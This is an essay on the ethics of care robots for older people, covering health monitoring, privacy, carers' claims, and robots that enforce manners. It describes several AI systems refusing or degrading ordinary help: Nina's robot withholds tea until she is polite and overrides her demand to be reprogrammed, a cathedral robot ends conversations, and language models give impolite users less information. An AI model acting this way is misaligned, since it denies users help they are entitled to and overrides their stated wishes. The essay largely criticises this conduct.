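A robot can work like an alarm clock and announce when a pill is due. It needs no information about what the user does, but she may come to rely on it and stop remembering for herself. Draper and Sorell see advantages in a robot that monitors whether she has taken the pill and reminds her only if she has not. This gives her a chance to remember unaided and avoids prompting her to take a second dose by mistake. They think the monitoring does not violate her privacy as long as she has agreed to it and nobody else can see the information.

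They would also have the robot alert someone if she misses enough doses to put herself in danger. This goes beyond the 2014 suggestion that a sensor could alert the user instead of a carer. They admit that it might take away the freedom other competent adults have not to follow their treatment, but they think the risk of harm may outweigh this.

They present the pill alarm as consistent with the fall alarm, but the cases differ. After a fall, Louis may be unable to get help or even answer. A woman who has skipped her heart tablets is probably up and about, and the robot can ask whether she forgot them or decided to stop. If she decided to stop, she has made a choice about her own treatment. An alert would not force her to take the tablets, and a nurse might discover that she had misunderstood what they were for. But the nurse would also learn something that other patients can keep to themselves.

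Draper and Sorell defend that kind of secrecy when the danger is less acute. One Dutch formal carer liked that patients "cannot cheat" when a robot sends their measurements straight to the doctor. But Draper and Sorell argue that the older person should control who sees the data, so professionals may not use it to check her honesty without her consent. She is then just as able to deceive her doctor as a patient without a robot. They are happy for a nurse and patient to go through the record together if the patient agrees, since that might show why a treatment is not working.

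On this view, Marie's nurse may not look up how often Marie walked to the window, but the robot might tell her if Marie stopped taking her antibiotics. The threshold for reporting is significant danger, which suits sudden harms better than slow ones. An ulcer that fails to heal for a year could harm Marie more than a few missed pills, though it would not justify an alarm on any single day.

In *Care relationships at stake*, a study of home healthcare staff who use digital medicine dispensers, a nurse described a woman with badly regulated diabetes who had three or four doses left over when staff came to replace her weekly dispenser. Staff had raised this with her several times, without effect, and she had not asked for more visits. The nurse hoped that a new digital dispenser would improve her blood sugar. Staff also said that they could learn from dispensers about the medication habits of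 patients who had declined home visits, and that the dispensers revealed aspects of people's lifestyles even when the users had helped to program them. This is close to the function creep that Draper and Sorell feared, and a user's consent to reminders does not by itself prevent it.

### Pausing the robot's monitoring

Draper and Sorell suggest that users might be able to interrupt monitoring for short or clearly defined periods, such as during a very private conversation. Louis could abuse this by pausing the monitoring every time he stood up, so limiting the length of each pause would not be enough to keep the fall alarm working. The robot would also need to limit how often he could pause it, or keep detecting falls while recording nothing else.

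A worse danger is that an abusive carer could force the older person to pause a robot that also watches for poor care. Draper and Sorell cite a UK survey in which 2.6% of people aged 66 and over living in private households reported mistreatment by a relative, close friend or care worker in the past year. They reply that a user who can pause the robot might be no worse off than if she had no robot, and they leave providers to weigh its value as a witness against her privacy. This reply assumes that the rest of her care stays the same. If the council has cut visits because she has a robot, she may have lost the people who would have noticed her bruises.

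Some formal carers disliked the idea of a robot recording their work, and one said it could "turn against me". Draper and Sorell do not think such recording would violate carers' privacy. They worry more about the older person, because a camera might film her undressed, and they would almost always require her consent. They make an exception when both poor care and intimidation are suspected, because she may have been pressured into refusing.

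### Privacy and safety in the UK principles

Sorell also helped draft *Principles of Robotics* (2016), five principles that came out of a retreat sponsored by two British research councils. Under the second, designers and operators should make robots comply, as far as practicable, with existing law and fundamental rights, including privacy. In *Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception*, Sorell and Draper (2017) criticise this principle because lawyers and philosophers understand privacy in competing ways. They also find a tension between the second principle and the third, which concerns safety.

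In 2014 they defined privacy as being able to pursue one's goals unobserved, and in 2016 as restricted access to information about a person. A robot that watches Louis all day but tells nobody threatens his privacy under the 2014 definition, but may leave it almost intact under the 2016 one. If he had agreed to the monitoring, the robot could also satisfy the law even if it never left him unobserved. A fall alarm has to observe him more or less constantly to keep him safe, so a general instruction to respect privacy does not tell an engineer whether to install it.

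Draper and Sorell rely on the later definition when they argue that a robot may intrude less than a human carer, because it has no curiosity and does not judge. It also avoids the conflict of loyalties a human carer would face after finding a stranger in the user's bed, if the user's wife asked about it. This advantage lasts only while other people cannot read the robot's data, so Draper and Sorell would normally let the older person veto sharing with particular groups, or with particular people in them. Louis could then send his blood pressure readings to his doctor but not to his sons.

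Many older participants would probably accept this arrangement. Drawing on the same focus groups, Jenkins and Draper (2015), in *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship*, found that the older people's groups were the most open to having a robot monitor health for professionals. This surprised the researchers, because older people would be the ones observed. A few older participants objected, and one called the monitoring "unethical".

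### What can carers ask for?

Louis's daughters-in-law have a good case for wanting an alert. They do much of the work that keeps him at home, and after he lay on the floor for hours they had to give him several days of extra care, which an alarm might have prevented. One older participant in Birmingham thought he owed them "a bit of a quid pro quo". A formal carer in Hertfordshire would have told him that accepting an alert was the bare minimum, because without it nobody would have any peace of mind and they could no longer support him at home.

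Jenkins and Draper argue that writers on care robots have neglected carers' interests, and that these should sometimes come first. They add that a relative may feel she ranks below the robot if it withholds information about things she would once have noticed herself, and may withdraw her help. Draper and Sorell point out that falls also use public health services. They think that the more someone depends on others, the more reason he has to cooperate in preventing further dependence. A disabling injury may also limit his own choices later, so his carers' convenience is not the only reason to prevent it.

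Alerts seem to relieve worry. Eldercare staff in the Swedish study *It is a matter of convenience* found it reassuring that sensors, cameras and alarms would alert them to emergencies, so they didn't have to supervise constantly. Lydahl (2023), in *Good care and adverse effects*, interviewed 14 municipal eldercare employees in Sweden and argues that researchers should study what care with such alarms neglects as well as the good it does. Both studies rely mainly on staff, so they are better evidence of what alerts do for carers than of whether older people willingly agree to them.

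Worry alone could hardly meet the burden of proof that Sorell and Draper place on carers, because an anxious enough family could then justify watching any frail person all day. The work carers do gives them a stronger claim, but mainly to decide what care they will provide. The daughters-in-law may tell Louis that they will not nurse him through another infection unless he accepts an alarm. He might find that hard to refuse, especially if he cannot stay at home without them, but he would still be making the decision, whereas reprogramming the robot despite his refusal would take it away from him.

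They could probably justify asking for the ten-minute alarm, because there was an actual injury, it made work for them, and the alarm would reveal little about him. An alert at every fall is harder to justify and would add to their work. Louis might prefer the robot to call a neighbour or a monitoring centre, as long as somebody came.

Participants did not consistently base a carer's authority on the work they do. Jenkins and Draper report that some participants in all three types of group thought Louis's sons should make these decisions, even though his daughters-in-law do the caring. The daughters-in-law would have more say than the sons if helping Louis entitled someone to a say in how he lives.

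### Online poker

The family also wants the robot to block the poker site that Louis visits in the evenings, where he often loses money. Participants generally thought that relatives had no right to stop him spending their inheritance. They took debt more seriously, and Draper and Sorell suggest that it might justify limiting his stakes to what he can afford. They stress that the same limit would apply to a younger adult who depended on others.

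Some participants argued instead that a robot in a caring role should not help with gambling at all. One compared it to a nurse coming in and suggesting a game of poker. But Louis found the gambling site himself, using the robot's tablet much as he might use a telephone to ring a bookmaker. Participants who favoured blocking the site added that he could still gamble some other way, but that would be harder for him because he has trouble getting out of his chair.

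Jenkins and Draper side with the family when a "relatively trivial" interest in gambling threatens to leave carers with debts. In England, at least, children do not normally inherit a parent's debts, because these come out of the estate. An older participant in Hertfordshire gave a more convincing example, in which a man loses so much that he has to sell his house and his family must find him somewhere to live. Nothing in the story suggests that Louis is close to that. A spending limit that he sets himself would guard against it and let him go on playing.

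## May a robot make an older person be polite?

The robots in Marie's and Louis's cases are meant to protect health and safety, but another part of the ACCOMPANY project was about manners. Designers at the University of Siena built a tablet that the user squeezes to call the Care-O-bot. Marti, Stienstra and colleagues (2014), in *Conceptual Framework for Social and Emphatic Behaviour for Robot Companion*, explain that a hard squeeze brings the robot quickly and a gentle one slowly. The screen can show a mask, a simple drawing of eyes whose lids change shape to suggest anger, surprise and other emotions.

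The designers also imagined a "moody" version. In their scenario, a user has been squeezing hard all day, and the robot turns its back. The user is too weak to manage alone, regrets having treated the robot as a slave, and decides to ask gently for help getting to bed.

*Using robots to modify the demanding or impolite behavior of older people* (Draper and Sorell, 2014) describes a milder response, in which the mask looks annoyed if someone squeezes for everything instead of only for urgent tasks. This is partly meant to keep isolated people in touch with norms of politeness and patience. In their framework article, Sorell and Draper call the robot "the local representative of the social world" for a user who may have little other company.

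An annoyed face can teach people only if they know what caused it. When six residents of a home in Siena, with an average age of 83, tried the tablet with a simulated robot, they noticed the robot's changes of expression and speed but could not clearly connect them to how they had squeezed. Marti and colleagues then added small motors that vibrate more strongly the harder the user squeezes. Even so, a person with stiff or shaky hands might set off the annoyed face without meaning to.

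### Nina's robot

The mask led Draper and Sorell to write their third focus-group case. Nina is 70 and had a stroke two years ago. She can use her arm again, but one side of her face droops slightly and she is self-conscious about it. Since the stroke she has been irritable. She shouts at her daughter, who has come to dread visiting, and two cleaners have refused to keep working for her, though she is usually polite with her friends. Her robot refuses sharp requests and withholds help until she says please and thank you. Nina is furious and insists that someone reprogram it to obey her however she asks.

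This goes well beyond the mask. Nina could ignore an annoyed face and still get her tea.

All three types of group responded in similar ways. Many participants thought first of Nina's stroke. "You can't tell people like that off!" said one older French participant. They thought that if the stroke had changed her personality, or if she was in pain, people should be tolerant and the robot should do as she asked. But a Dutch formal carer pointed out that Nina manages to be civil to her friends. Draper and Sorell had deliberately left it unclear how much she could control herself.

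Some participants approved of the programming because Nina would be better off if she were nicer. Her carers might stay, and her daughter might come more often. Others thought rudeness was wrong in itself, even towards a machine.

Many replied that a machine cannot be hurt. An older participant in Birmingham said that a cleaner has a right to respect and can threaten to leave, but that a robot has no rights at work. A few saw an advantage in this, since Nina could take out her anger on the robot instead of a person, but an older Dutch participant expected that yelling at the robot would only make things worse.

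Some participants objected to the robot trying to change Nina at all. One said it should not treat a woman of seventy like "a naughty child", and another said that a daughter who dislikes her mother's behaviour can visit less often. Draper and Sorell thought participants saw changing Nina's manners as changing who she is. Participants did not react the same way to coercive behaviour by humans in the other cases, so their objection was partly to the robot.

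Participants also feared that the robot would ignore an urgent call. People in trouble shout, and if Nina had another stroke, she might be unable to say "please". The Siena tablet treats a hard squeeze as a sign of urgency, whereas Nina's robot withholds help when her tone is sharp. The robot could make an exception for emergencies, but her tone might be the only sign of one.

### The argument from rehabilitation

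Draper and Sorell defend robots of this kind by comparing them to rehabilitation. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

- The user has agreed to have the robot and knew beforehand what it does, including keeping her in touch with social norms.
- Illness excuses people from some ordinary expectations, but in return they should cooperate with efforts to help them recover.
- Uncomfortable rehabilitation is acceptable if it benefits the patient overall, keeps harm to a minimum, and has her agreement to both the aim and the method.
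- If a human may put a patient through discomfort on these terms, so may a machine with the same safeguards.
- So where people would not put up with a patient's rudeness, there may be reasons to program a robot not to put up with it either.

They answer the objection that a servant should obey by saying that this robot's job is rehabilitation, which the user has accepted in general terms. The robot should therefore follow the norms of rehabilitation rather than her wishes from moment to moment.

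The idea that patients owe their helpers something comes from an earlier paper by Draper and Sorell, *Patients' responsibilities in medical ethics* (2002), which complained that medical ethics places nearly all the duties on doctors. They argued that being vulnerable does not free patients from obligations, and that autonomy includes a willingness to take the consequences of one's decisions. They added that certain duties of patients make up for the "captivity" of doctors, who would otherwise be unfairly bound to help. *Limits on patient responsibility* (2005) defends the imbalance, arguing that strong moral reasons support giving patients' duties a relatively small role. Even if Nina has a duty to be civil, showing that anyone may enforce it by withholding help takes a further argument.

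Draper and Sorell consider it more controversial for a robot to encourage good manners than to encourage simple physiotherapy. Autonomy protects a person's freedom to be nasty and take the consequences, but recovery requires cooperation, and manners lie on the boundary between the two. They also think any protest should arguably come from Nina's daughter and cleaners, who would be wrong to delegate it to a robot. But they hold that it is not entirely reasonable for a user to resist a robot's demands for cooperation when these are part of a plan she has agreed to. They accept changing the squeeze function to prevent misuse, and letting the mask show disapproval of choices that undermine rehabilitation or independence. They conclude only that programming like that of Nina's robot "may be acceptable" in that context.

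### Did Nina agree?

The argument depends heavily on consent, because the patient's agreement is part of what makes painful physiotherapy acceptable. Draper and Sorell say in a footnote that they assume consent, but the story does not mention Nina agreeing to anything, or who programmed the robot. Participants who disliked the programming may have imagined that someone had imposed it on her. If so, their objections do not count against the robot that Draper and Sorell defend.

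Suppose Nina did agree. After losing two cleaners, she might well ask for a robot that ignores her when she snaps, in the hope of keeping the third. She would expect to be annoyed when it refused her, so her annoyance would not show that she had changed her mind.

But Nina is not only angry about a cup of tea. She also demands that the robot work differently from now on, and a competent person can make that decision even when she is angry. If the provider doubts that she means it, someone can ask her again when she is calm. Her earlier agreement, like Marie's, might then allow the provider to take the robot away, but not to let it keep refusing her.

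### Is politeness part of recovery?

Draper and Sorell say that illness excuses people from expectations such as working and being polite, in return for cooperating with treatment. On this account, a patient who swears at her physiotherapist but does all her exercises is doing what is required of her. This makes it hard for Draper and Sorell to show that Nina owes the robot politeness, unless politeness is part of the treatment.

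Rehabilitation gives some reason to make Nina be polite, since it is meant to restore as much of a patient's former independence as possible, and her temper is driving away people whose help she needs to live at home. But she has not lost the ability to be polite, since she is still polite to her friends. She has also regained the use of her arm, and the story mentions no ongoing treatment. If she is no longer a patient, illness does not excuse her rudeness, but she also has no special duty to cooperate with rehabilitation. She is then like many other bad-tempered adults, and hardly anyone would give a bad-tempered man of 45 a robot that withheld his tea to make him polite.

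It is also doubtful that politeness learned with the robot would carry over to how Nina treats her daughter. BYU's *Are Siri and Alexa making us ruder?* (2019), a university press release, describes a study of 274 people that found little reason to worry that ordering voice assistants about makes adults ruder to other people. This mildly supports those who saw the robot as a harmless outlet, though giving curt orders is not the same as venting anger. It is less encouraging for the idea that the robot could teach manners. If people keep their manners towards machines separate from their manners towards each other, Nina could learn to say "please" to the robot and go on shouting at her daughter. The study did not test whether enforced politeness towards a machine carries over to people.

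### If she cannot help it

Participants who blamed the stroke wanted everyone to tolerate Nina's behaviour. Draper and Sorell point out that respect for autonomy cannot be their reason, because if Nina cannot control her rudeness, she has not chosen it and it does not express her autonomy. Compassion would be a better reason, but it has limits, because her daughter suffers whether or not Nina can help it. Draper and Sorell call the daughter a captive of this behaviour, since family duty probably binds her more tightly than a job binds the cleaners.

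They are right about the rudeness, but a person who cannot control her tone may still be able to decide how she wants her robot to work. Her demand for reprogramming is autonomous even if her outbursts are not, so respect for autonomy can support that demand.

Withholding help would also be pointless if Nina could not do what the robot required, because it would only leave her without her drink. Draper and Sorell accept that the robot may serve as an outlet for harshness that people cannot help. They also say that the limits on what human carers should have to endure do not apply to robots, because incessant demands cannot exhaust them. So if Nina cannot control herself, their reasoning suggests that the robot should put up with her.

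### No dignity to defend

If the older person can control herself, the comparison with human helpers matters more. A cleaner who walks out is protecting herself from further insults, while a physiotherapist who insists on another painful repetition is acting for the patient's benefit. Only the physiotherapist's reason applies to a robot, because the exercise does the patient the same good whoever insists on it, but a robot has no feelings or dignity to protect. The argument from captivity fails for the same reason. Patients' duties may compensate a doctor or a daughter who cannot easily leave, but a robot needs no compensation.

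So the only reason left for the robot to refuse is that refusing would be good for Nina or the people around her. Refusing for that reason is a form of discipline, and a competent adult can reasonably ask who authorised it. Nina's daughter, by contrast, needs nobody's permission to say that she will leave if Nina shouts.

Observers may still feel that a rude person deserves rude treatment. In *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (2024), Kaptelinin, Bensch and colleagues had 24 students sit with a customer, played by a researcher, while a robot waiter served them. The students generally judged a rude robot badly, but they commonly found its behaviour fairer and easier to justify if the customer had been rude first. They were young bystanders in a pretend café, and none of them depended on the robot for water. Kaptelinin and colleagues distinguish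 their waiter from Nina's robot, which follows a strategy for changing her behaviour rather than answering rudeness with rudeness.

They also cite the linguist Robin Lakoff's three rules of politeness: do not impose, give options, and be friendly. Nina's robot breaks at least the first two.

### Machines that correct their users

Researchers and companies have tried milder versions of what Nina's robot does. The University of Bremen's *Polite interaction with language assistants* describes an experiment with a voice assistant that stopped carrying out requests if they were too rude. The researchers' paper, *If You Ask Nicely*, explains that they tested how 20 adults reacted to such rebukes, but that the original worry was about children who spoke to other people in the commanding tone they used with machines. Google also had children in mind when it added "Pretty Please" to its voice assistant.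 Inverse reported that this feature rewards polite requests with a more distinctive reply and does not reprimand anyone for leaving out the "please", so it is less strict with children than Nina's robot is with her at 70.

Correction can work, but it may work least well on people like Nina. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) reviews earlier research in which gracious corrections by voice assistants made users more polite but provoked resistance in those who felt morally judged. *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (2025) describes a robot in a cathedral that ended conversations with visitors who repeatedly strayed from the subject of the building. When it did this to one group, a visitor called it "a whore". This is only one incident, but it shows that a machine's refusal can provoke the behaviour that Nina's robot is supposed to stop.

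Sternness may be more useful for exercise. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) mentions a study in which people exercised harder with an impolite robot than with a polite one, because the impolite robot made them feel more competitive. This fits Draper and Sorell's view that physiotherapy is the easier case, though the robot in that study did not refuse people anything they needed.

A rule about saying "please" would also catch far more than rudeness. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified how people addressed an AI system in 250,000 conversations:

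| Tone | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Rude | 0.9% |
| Blunt | 81.5% |
| Neutral | 11.6% |
| Polite | 5.6% |
| Deferential | 0.4% |

A robot that refused only rude users would have turned away fewer than one in a hundred, while one that insisted on conventional courtesies, as Nina's does, might have delayed about 94%. People may speak differently to a robot at home, but they are unlikely to stay polite all day. *No Universal Courtesy* also cites an experiment with 1,684 people in which politeness towards an AI system declined over a single session.

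Newer assistants may treat rude users differently even if nobody decided they should. In *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue*, Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner (2026) ran 18,000 simulated conversations about cooking with three language models. Impolite users got wordy answers that delivered up to 48% less information for the energy used than polite users' answers did. If a care robot ran on such a model, Nina's tone could affect the help she got without her agreeing to it or even noticing. Her provider would have to test for this before it could tell her what the robot does.

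### Does this fit the priority of autonomy?

Sorell and Draper normally allow autonomy to be overridden only when there is a serious danger, and Nina's rudeness does not pose one. Yet in the framework article, they give the example of a robot that adjusts its behaviour to the user's tone of voice, a feature that might be therapeutic even if it is unwelcome. That sounds like the paternalism they oppose elsewhere.

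However, they added the condition that the robot must accommodate itself to individual users "rather than coming up with an agenda of its own". An annoyed mask can meet this condition if the user can switch it off, because she is then free to carry on as before. Nina's robot does not meet it, because it follows someone else's plan for her even though she has said clearly what she wants.

The 2002 view of autonomy does not justify withholding tea either. For Nina, taking the consequences of being rude means losing cleaners and seeing less of her daughter. Going without tea is a consequence only because somebody programmed the robot to withhold it. The risk of losing the people who keep her at home is a reason to warn Nina, even if a small penalty now may seem kinder than letting her lose them. Her daughter can give that warning more convincingly than a machine that is not upset by being shouted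 at.
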